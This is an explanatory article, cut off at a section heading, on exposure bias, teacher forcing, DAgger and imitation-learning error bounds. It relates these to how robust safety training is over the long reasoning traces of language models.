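# Exposure bias and on-policy training for safety in reasoning models

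## What is exposure bias?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the text a language model learns from and the text it continues in use. The model is trained to predict the next word of passages that people or other models wrote, but in use it continues passages that it wrote itself, including any mistakes in them. Researchers in machine translation and image captioning named the problem in 2015, when a typical output was one sentence long. It matters again because reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer. Some researchers suspect that, because of exposure bias, training on short examples of safe behaviour does little to keep these models safe during such long reasoning.

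A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the whole text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. Two terms from reinforcement learning describe this process. The *state*, or prefix, is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each next token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of a response, $y_{<t}$ for those before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The probability of the whole response is then

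$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The model cannot delete a token it has generated. A wrong digit at position 40 remains part of the state at every later position, even if the model then writes a correction.

### Given text and self-written text

The standard way to train such a model is *teacher forcing*, a name that *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). The training program gives the model a prefix from an existing text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. It does this at every position, always using the earlier tokens from the text, even where the model would have written different ones.

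A pair of formulas makes the contrast with generation exact. Let $q(a \mid s)$ be the probability that token $a$ ought to have in state $s$. The loss in that one state is

$$\ell_\theta(s) = -\sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal $q$. Averaging it over prefixes from a data set $D$ gives the teacher-forcing loss. Averaging it over prefixes that the model generated gives the loss that counts in use:

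$$L_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \ell_\theta(x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad L_{\text{model}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \ell_\theta(x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The two losses differ only in the source of $y$. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats them as one objective in which the distribution over states can be swapped. Because of exposure bias, a low $L_{\text{data}}$ does not guarantee a low $L_{\text{model}}$.

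There is also a practical difference, and much of the later work depends on it. For $L_{\text{data}}$, the data already contains the target, since the next token in the text is a sample from $q$. A prefix that only the model has written has no continuation in the data, so a human expert or a stronger model has to supply one.

A perfect model would not have exposure bias. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a model whose next-token probabilities match the data exactly also generates text with the same distribution as the data, so its own prefixes would resemble the training prefixes. In an imperfect model, a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely. This process is called compounding error. Imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from an expert's behaviour, has bounds on this growth in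 errors and a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert shows what the learner should have done in the states the learner reached.

Teacher forcing can fail for reasons other than exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which several paths leave a central node of a graph and only one reaches the goal. During training, the model's input contains the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict each later node by looking up the single edge that continues the path. It never learns the one hard step, choosing the right path at the start. The model therefore fails on its training distribution, before any of its own mistakes enter its input.

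### The proposals of 2015

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed gradually exposing a model to its own output during training, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. In *scheduled sampling*, the model receives the correct previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise one from its own predictions, with a new random choice at each token. Training starts at $\epsilon = 1$, which is plain teacher forcing, and $\epsilon$ falls from there. Whichever token the model receives, the target is the token at that position in the reference text.

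On a standard set of captioned images, the method raised BLEU-4, a score for the overlap of short word sequences with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Bengio and colleagues also used it in the system that won that year's captioning challenge on the same data. A model that received only its own tokens from the start of training scored just 11.2 on BLEU-4. When the researchers used random words instead of the model's predictions, BLEU-4 still rose to 29.2, and random words produced more than half of the full gain on CIDEr, another caption score. So part of the benefit came from training on corrupted input of any kind.

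The name "exposure bias" comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which applied it to models trained only on the training data and never on their own predictions. The paper credits SEARN, a 2009 algorithm, with the idea of training on a model's own predictions. It also identifies a problem with scheduled sampling, which keeps the target at each position fixed regardless of what the model has written. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

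Their alternative, MIXER, begins with teacher forcing. The model then writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself, without a word-by-word target. The complete result receives one score, and reinforcement learning makes the model's word choices more likely if the score beats an estimated average. The self-written part is extended backwards until it covers the whole sentence. Reinforcement learning made no progress when the model started from random weights.

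| Task (score) | Teacher forcing | Fixed targets, mixed prefixes | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks in these tests by Ranzato and colleagues, but it trains the model both on its own prefixes and directly on the score used in the test. The method in the middle column, essentially scheduled sampling, changes only the prefixes. It improved translation a good deal and captioning a little, but made summarisation worse. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much exposure bias alone had hurt performance.

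Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, then showed that the fixed targets are a fault in the objective itself. He worked with sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's. The part of the scheduled-sampling loss that concerns the second symbol is

$$\epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[P(x_2 \mid x_1{=}z)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid x_1{=}z)\big] + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid x_1{=}z)\big].$$

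KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The left-hand term is teacher forcing. In the right-hand term, the model sampled $z$ itself, so the second symbol of the reference is independent of $z$, and the best possible prediction is the overall frequency of second symbols. Suppose half of all captions read "red apple" and half read "green pear". At $\epsilon = 0$, the model that minimizes the objective writes "apple" and "pear" equally often after "red". At $\epsilon = \tfrac12$, it still writes "red pear" in a quarter of the captions that begin with "red". More data does not correct this error, so statisticians call the objective inconsistent.

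Huszár speculated that the method had won a competition because training stopped well short of convergence and happened to land on an improvement. He also doubted that exposure bias was the cause of the strange outputs. Teacher forcing minimises $\mathrm{KL}[P\|Q]$, which penalises a model heavily for giving real text too little probability but only lightly for giving some probability to text that nobody would write. He thought this alone could explain the outputs. For generation he preferred $\mathrm{KL}[Q\|P]$, an average over the model's own samples, but computing it requires the probability of those samples under $P$, which a finite set of examples does not provide. On-policy distillation later avoided this problem by using a teacher model in place of $P$.

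Lamb and colleagues accepted Huszár's objection a year later, but held that the gains from scheduled sampling suggested a problem with teacher forcing that needed fixing. They also found that, by step 500, a speech model's internal activations during free generation occupied a different region from its activations under teacher forcing. Their method trains a second network to distinguish the two modes, and trains the generator to make them harder to distinguish. This reduced the distance between the centres of the two regions by 40%. The method barely improved prediction of written text, but that test uses given prefixes and so would miss most of the intended benefit. Work towards the same aim has continued beyond the recurrent networks of that period, and *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) offers two further ways to make training resemble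 generation.

### Off-policy and on-policy training

Current work describes the same contrast in reinforcement learning terms. *Off-policy* training uses states that the current model did not produce, while *on-policy* training uses states that it has just produced.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and tends to begin with "2 + 3 = 5, so". A *demonstration*, a fixed example of the desired output, might read "3 × 4 = 12, and 2 + 12 = 14". Off-policy training on this demonstration makes each of its tokens more probable, but it never includes the opening "2 + 3 = 5, so", and the model gets no practice recovering from it. In on-policy training, the model first writes a *rollout*, one complete output sampled during training, which might be "2 + 3 = 5, so the answer is 20". It then gets feedback on that text, which may be a single score for the wrong answer, as in reinforcement learning,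 or a teacher model's score for every token, as in on-policy distillation.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy learning to watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, because a player who loses isn't told which move lost the game.

The word "current" in the definitions matters because, as Song and Zheng note, a rollout goes stale as training continues. The updated model would no longer visit the same states with the same frequency, and rescoring an old rollout with the teacher does not fix this. Scheduled sampling made the states partly on-policy but left the targets off-policy, which caused its problems.

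### Reasoning models and their safety training

A reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, text for its own use, before its final answer. One common way to train such a model is reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the core of this training as repeatedly sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the parameters to make the correct ones more likely. Heavy training of this kind tends to lengthen the traces, which can run to thousands of tokens on hard problems, whereas the headlines and captions in Ranzato and colleagues' experiments stopped at 15 words. The other common method is to train a model by teacher forcing on the traces of an existing reasoning model.

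Developers often combine the two kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open-weight reasoning model, describes four stages: imitation of thousands of demonstrations, reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. For the second round of imitation, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the developers sampled about 600,000 reasoning examples from the partly trained model and kept only correct responses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that trains an agentic expert and an alignment expert, each by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and merges them by on-policy distillation.

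Safety training usually takes one of two forms. In imitation, developers pair harmful requests with safe demonstrations, such as a brief refusal or a short trace that ends in one, and train the model on them with teacher forcing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, a judge (usually another model) scores its safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used reinforcement learning, with a harmlessness score that covers the entire response. Imitation of fixed demonstrations is off-policy, while reinforcement learning is on-policy, at least in its strict form. If exposure bias weakens safety training, the weakness should show most in models that imitated short demonstrations, and late in long traces, past the length of those demonstrations.

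Tests of such training measure a *harmful-response rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a response the judge considers harmful. If 30 of 200 requests get such a response, the rate is 15%. The same model would have a different rate with a stricter judge or more cleverly written requests. A model can bring the rate to zero by refusing everything, so careful tests also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The *safety tax* is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training causes. If a model solves 70% of a set of maths problems before safety training and 64% afterwards, the tax on that set is six percentage points.

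## How do small errors grow, and how does DAgger limit them?

Imitation learning theory describes how fast the damage from exposure bias can grow with the length of a run. Researchers developed it largely for driving and video games, but it also applies to text. A learner tries to copy an expert for $T$ steps, and its choice in each state affects the next state. For a language model, the choice is a token, the state is the prefix, and $T$ is the length of the response. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to make the expert's choices in the states that the expert reached. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that teacher forcing is a special case of behaviour cloning.

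### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. The expert $\pi^*$ always makes the same choice in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose differently from the expert at step $t$, given that the expert made all the earlier choices, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of the $\epsilon_t$. A test on held-out demonstrations measures this average.

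1. Until its first slip, the learner has made the expert's choices, so it is still among the expert's states. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. After the slip, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and a small $\epsilon$ puts no limit on its errors there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at all $T-t+1$ steps from the slip to the end.
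3. Adding up over the possible times of the first slip gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because a longer run gives the learner more chances to slip and leaves more steps to go wrong after an early slip. When the slip rate is the same at every step, the sum in the middle is $\tfrac12 T(T+1)\epsilon$, about half the final bound. The sum reaches the full $T^2\epsilon$ when all the slips fall on the first step, where the learner slips with probability $T\epsilon$ and then loses all $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that examples with quadratic growth exist, so a better proof could not remove the square.

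A toy case gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model slips with probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ at each step, and every step from its first slip onwards is bad. Step $t$ is good only if none of the first $t$ steps was a slip, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. The expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big] \;=\; T - \frac{(1-\epsilon)\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big]}{\epsilon}.$$

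If the model never recovers from a slip, it takes about 1.3 bad steps on average in a 50-step run and about 1,136 in a 2,000-step run. The longer run has 40 times as many steps but roughly 900 times as many bad ones. A test on the expert's prefixes would still show 99.9% accuracy at both lengths. If the model instead repairs each slip at once, the expected numbers of bad steps are 0.05 and 2.

| What follows a slip | Bad steps out of 50 | Bad steps out of 2,000 |
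|---|---|---|
| Every later step is bad | 1.3 | 1,136 |
| Steps stay bad until another slip happens to cancel the first | 1.2 | 755 |
| Ten bad steps, counting the slip, then recovery | at most 0.5 | at most 20 |
| Immediate repair | 0.05 | 2 |

The second row uses a formula from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite. It applies to a task of copying one of two symbols, where a slip flips the symbol and the model then copies the wrong one until it slips again. All the rows use the same $\epsilon$, so the differences between them come entirely from what happens after a slip.

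### How DAgger works

Behaviour cloning lacks data on the states that follow a slip. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects that data by repeating a cycle:

1. **Act.** The current learner acts for $T$ steps, and the algorithm records every state it reaches.
2. **Query.** The expert gives the choice it would have made in each of those states.
3. **Aggregate.** The algorithm adds these pairs of states and choices to the data from all earlier rounds.
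4. **Retrain.** A new learner trains on the whole collection.

In the first round the expert usually acts, so the dataset begins with ordinary demonstrations. The expert may also take some steps in later rounds, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, because an untrained learner spends much of its time in states that a better one would never visit. At the end, the algorithm keeps the learner that does best in validation.

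In the earlier arithmetic example, a model given 2 + 3 × 4 begins "2 + 3 = 5, so". The expert has to continue that exact text, perhaps with "wait, the multiplication comes first". Unlike scheduled sampling, DAgger changes the targets along with the states, so it avoids the inconsistency Huszár found.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. A simple linear controller learned from a human player how to steer based on the game's images. Training on more laps of human driving didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

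In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no example of what to do when it stood right against one, and often stayed there. Players trained with DAgger ended up in that position too, but the planner then provided examples of how to get out of it. DAgger's players travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

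A third test, closer to text, involved reading handwritten words one character at a time, using the previous predicted character as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% after training with correct previous characters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest, but a wrong character could affect later predictions only through that clue, and the image of each new character provided fresh evidence. A language model has much less of this protection, since most of its input late in a long trace is text it generated.

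### The cost of one slip

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with $u$, a bound on the extra cost of a single mistake. If one wrong choice is made in a state that the learner reaches, and the expert acts from then on, the total cost is at most $u$ higher than if the expert had also made that choice. Later papers usually write this bound as $\mu$ and call a task that has one *$\mu$-recoverable*.

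To see how $u$ enters the bound, imagine runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. At $t=0$ the expert does everything, and at $t=T$ the learner does. Raising $t$ by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner has reached. If the two agree there, the cost stays the same, and if they disagree it rises by at most $u$. Let $\epsilon$ now stand for the average rate of disagreement in the learner's own states. The $T$ changes then add up to

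$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

A driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back within seconds, so $u$ is small however long the journey is. But if the car goes over a cliff, the driver loses the rest of the journey, so $u$ is of order $T$ and the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

Safety tests usually judge a whole response. If a harmful response has a loss of 1 and a harmless one has a loss of 0, no slip can add more than 1 to the loss, so the harm grows at most in proportion to $T$. The harm can still be large, because at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the chance of at least one slip is about 5% in 50 steps and 86% in 2,000. Here $u$ is the rise in the probability of a harmful response when one token is wrong and the expert writes the rest. If the expert fails to recover in one case in a hundred, $u$ is 0.01, and at the same $\epsilon$, slips over 2,000 steps can add at most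 two percentage points to the harmful-response rate.

### The role of no-regret learning

The bound with $u$ requires a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, which change whenever the learner does. Each round of retraining might fix old mistakes but lead the learner to new states where it makes new ones. Ross and colleagues ruled this out with a tool from online learning, the study of repeated decisions under changing losses.

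They treat each round $i$ as a move in a game. The learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and only then does its loss function $\ell_i$ appear: the disagreement with the expert on the states that $\pi_i$ reached. The learner's average *regret* after $N$ rounds is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret* method guarantees

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

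Each term $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is a policy's loss in its own states, which is the quantity that matters in use. Write $\epsilon_N$ for the loss of the best single policy on all the states so far. The average of the $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is then at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and at least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as the average. Retraining on everything collected so far is itself a known no-regret method, Follow-The-Leader, provided the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). This is why DAgger keeps the old data. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies satisfies

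$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$.

This guarantee has two weak points. Its $\epsilon_N$ measures how well a single policy can copy the expert across every kind of state the learners have reached, including those reached by poor early policies. For a small model, this may be much harder than copying the expert on its usual path, which is what the $\epsilon$ in the quadratic bound measures. The theorem also assumes unlimited sample runs in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the required number of rounds grows with $u^2T^2$, which is in the millions for $u=1$ and $T=2{,}000$. The kart needed 15 rounds, so this worst-case figure is a poor guide to practice.

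The no-regret assumption can also fail. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, studied learners that must pick each policy from a fixed class that may not contain the expert. When the loss counts wrong choices, no such algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. They restored the guarantee by allowing mixtures of policies. A large neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so DAgger's theorem does not strictly apply to language models, but it does explain why training on states the learner itself reaches could help.

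### When queries to the expert do not help

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked whether any method could beat the quadratic rate. The older examples had not settled this, because they only linked a given error rate to a given loss. In the example from 2010, a single demonstration is enough for behaviour cloning to copy the expert perfectly. Rajaraman and colleagues instead counted data. With $|S|$ possible states and $n$ demonstrations, they proved that every method has a worst case in which it loses at least of order

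$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{n}.$$

The same limit holds for a learner that can act for $n$ runs and query the expert at every step. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain the construction in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. At each step, the learner has about a $|S|/n$ chance of making a mistake because it has never seen what the expert does in its current state. By step $t$, the chance of having made a mistake is about $|S|t/n$. Because mistakes are permanent, these chances add up over all steps to an error of order $|S|T^2/n$. Being able to query the expert doesn't help with states that never came up during training.

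The worst case therefore depends on a trap that even the expert could not escape. Later in 2021, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues removed the trap in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* by assuming $\mu$-recoverability. Under this assumption, a learner that can query the expert loses only on the order of $\mu|S|T/n$, up to logarithmic factors, while a learner restricted to fixed demonstrations can still lose on the order of $|S|T^2/n$. With $T = 2{,}000$ and $\mu = 10$, the two rates differ by a factor of 200. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) also proves an advantage over behaviour cloning under recoverability, when the expert is deterministic and the learner can copy it exactly.

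The quadratic rate also doesn't apply when the learner knows in advance which state each choice leads to. The best possible rate is then $T^{3/2}$, even without queries. Text generation meets this condition, since the next state is the old prefix plus the new token. But all these formulas contain $|S|$, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ prefixes of length ten. The formulas cannot predict a language model's error rate because they treat every prefix as a separate problem, while a language model generalises from one prefix to another.

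### When cloning does not suffer from length

Foster and colleagues obtained a very different result in 2024 by taking generalisation into account. In the form that Rohatgi and colleagues give for text, it concerns a class $\Pi$ of candidate models that contains the expert. Training picks the model that gives $n$ complete demonstrations the highest probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

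$$D_H^2\big(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $P_{\hat\pi}$ and $P_{\pi^*}$ are the distributions of whole responses from the model and the expert, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between them, which is zero when they are equal. If whole responses are scored between 0 and 1 in any way, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. With five million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most about 0.063, whether responses are 50 or 2,000 tokens long.

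This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more examples, so if the model uses the same parameters at every position, the error per step can fall as $T$ rises, and the chance of an error somewhere in the response need not grow. In the worst case constructed in 2020, the expert's choice in one state at one time gives no information about its choice in any other state or at any other time, so the number of choices to learn separately rises with $T$ and this benefit disappears.

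How far the theorem applies to safety training depends on its conditions.

| Condition | Does a language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's choice | Yes, in ordinary next-token training |
| The same parameters serve every position | Yes, in standard transformers |
| One bounded score covers the whole response | Yes, for a verdict of harmful or harmless |
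| Some model in the class matches the expert exactly | Doubtful, especially when a small model copies a large one |
| Training finds the best fit to the demonstrations | Only approximately |
| Demonstrations are complete, independent samples of the expert's behaviour, on the same kinds of prompt as in use | Often not, in safety training |

The last condition is a particular problem for short safety demonstrations. A model that perfectly copied an expert who refuses within two sentences would never write a long harmful trace on the prompts in the demonstrations. If it does write one, either the copy is imperfect or the prompt is of a kind that the demonstrations left out, which attackers deliberately look for. In the second case, the problem starts before the model has written anything, so exposure bias is at most part of the explanation.

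For real networks, the bound is also less reassuring, because a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, and a few thousand demonstrations then give no useful guarantee. Large networks often generalise much better than such counts suggest, so the theorem is stronger evidence that length need not hurt performance than that it doesn't in practice.

Rohatgi and colleagues constructed cases in which no model in the class matches the expert. The best available model is close to the expert, but training with log loss produces one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order $T$, up to the maximum. If the best model's squared distance is 0.001, the trained model's could be of order 0.05 at 50 tokens and near the maximum at 2,000. A more elaborate statistical method avoids this growth but is impractical to compute. No objective that adds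 up separate losses for each token can avoid it, including the objectives of interactive imitation methods. So changing the training states would not fully compensate for a model that is too small.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) emphasises that the measure of error matters here too. With enough data, training with log loss finds the best available model as measured by the KL divergence from the expert's responses to the model's, the measure Huszár distrusted.

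### What on-policy data needs

Foster's result left open why on-policy methods often work better in practice, and two papers from 2026 offer explanations. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners too small to reproduce the expert's policy. Such a learner may still be able to estimate how good each choice is, which can be much simpler than predicting which of several equally good choices the expert would make. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own path and uses the answers to learn these estimates. They prove that OVI succeeds whenever the learner can represent the true values, and that fixed demonstrations are not enough under that assumption alone. In simulated control tasks, OVI also beat DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. DAgger queries the expert too, so the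 queries alone did not produce the whole benefit.

The other explanation is that experts make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that sees a noisy expert but must match the expert without the noise. The amount of data needed to learn from fixed demonstrations can grow exponentially with length. For a variant of on-policy distillation, it grows only polynomially, and this variant also did better in experiments on synthetic and natural-language tasks. A simple calculation suggests why length matters so much. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, about 61% of 50-step demonstrations are free of errors, but only about two in a billion 2,000-step demonstrations are. A learner that can return to a clean state and query the expert there does not need a flawless demonstration.

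On-policy data can limit compounding errors the way DAgger does only if mistakes are recoverable. Mistakes in a reasoning trace seem recoverable if only the final answer counts, because a model that has written down a harmful plan can reject it in the next sentence and still refuse. But a model that acts through tools may already have deleted a file or sent a message by the time it reconsiders, so $u$ can be large no matter how good the later reasoning is.

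DAgger also needs an expert that can label the states the learner reaches. The planner in the Mario experiment could do this anywhere in the game, but no human could supply the right next token at thousands of positions in every rollout. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model instead, and *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes DAgger and behaviour cloning in its theoretical background. The teacher has to judge text that it would not have written. If it tends to continue a harmful plan that has already started, its labels teach the student to do the same. Because $u$ is defined with the expert taking over after a mistake, how recoverable the mistake is depends on what the teacher would do from that point.

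## Do today's language models stumble on their own earlier output?

Language models often do worse when their context contains earlier mistakes, and controlled experiments have confirmed this in models from 2025 and 2026. It is less clear whether exposure bias is the cause. A model may lack practice recovering from its own mistakes, but it may also have learned that text with errors usually goes on to contain more.

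### The dispute over self-recovery

If exposure bias matters, a model should write better after a genuine prefix, taken from real text, than after one it wrote itself, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found almost no gap. The researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it genuine and model-written prefixes of 20 to 60 words, and scored the next 20 words. Genuine prefixes improved the scores by about 1% at most, whatever their length. Human raters saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context. Replacing 30% of the words in a genuine prefix with random ones lowered the score by about 10%. But when the researchers shuffled the words of a prefix instead, the damage faded as the model kept writing, which they called self-recovery.

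Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the next-token probabilities of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with those of an "oracle", a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In outputs of up to 512 tokens, total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length, close to the worst case in imitation learning theory. When GPT-2 sampled normally, its total error was 39% higher than its error rate on genuine prefixes would predict, and this excess rose to 61% when it always chose the most probable token. Most of this extra error did not show up in perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts given text.

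He et al. used short prefixes and scores with an upper limit, while Arora et al. used longer outputs and an unbounded loss, so a few very bad states could dominate the latter's total. Arora et al.'s oracle had learned from ordinary articles, so it is also a doubtful standard for the endless repetition that GPT-2 sometimes produced.

Researchers still use such measures. *DistillLens* (2026) applies a modified version of Arora and colleagues' excess error to models that learn from a teacher model. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies a small model for images and text, and reports that the gap between total error on the model's own prefixes and total error on given prefixes widened with length. This does not show that mistakes lead to more mistakes, because the gap would also widen if every token added the same small excess.

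### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They wanted to separate carrying out a plan (execution) from making one. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total, and reply with only the new total. The user's words are the plan, and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge.

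The researchers gave this task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty lay in combining these steps while keeping track of a total.

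Accuracy on individual turns fell too. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counts only once. The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

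Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But planted errors still lowered their accuracy, and the effect tended to grow with model size. Only thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before each reply, removed this effect. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong.

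Exposure bias alone does not easily explain the effect of model size, because if imperfect training were the problem, better models should suffer less from it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is stronger in larger models. A perfect predictor of human text would also predict another wrong answer from someone who has got 50 sums wrong. The experiment shows that prefixes containing errors cause further errors, as exposure bias requires, but it does not show that the cause is a lack of training on self-written prefixes.

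Other work has found similar effects. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited models' own earlier answers in a DNA sequence task where the answers hardly depend on one another, and found that the correctness of earlier answers affected that of later ones. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed the same wrong solution in five earlier turns of a conversation and then asked the question again, which cut accuracy on coding problems by an average of 36% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also planted randomly chosen wrong answers to a set of science questions. After ten repetitions, at least three quarters of the wrong answers in seven smaller models were copies of the planted one.

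Even an explicit error message may not help a very small model. In a code-repair test in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), after one command failed, the probability that a model with 360 million parameters assigned to that same command, among a set of candidates, rose from 0.09 to 0.86.

### Errors without earlier errors

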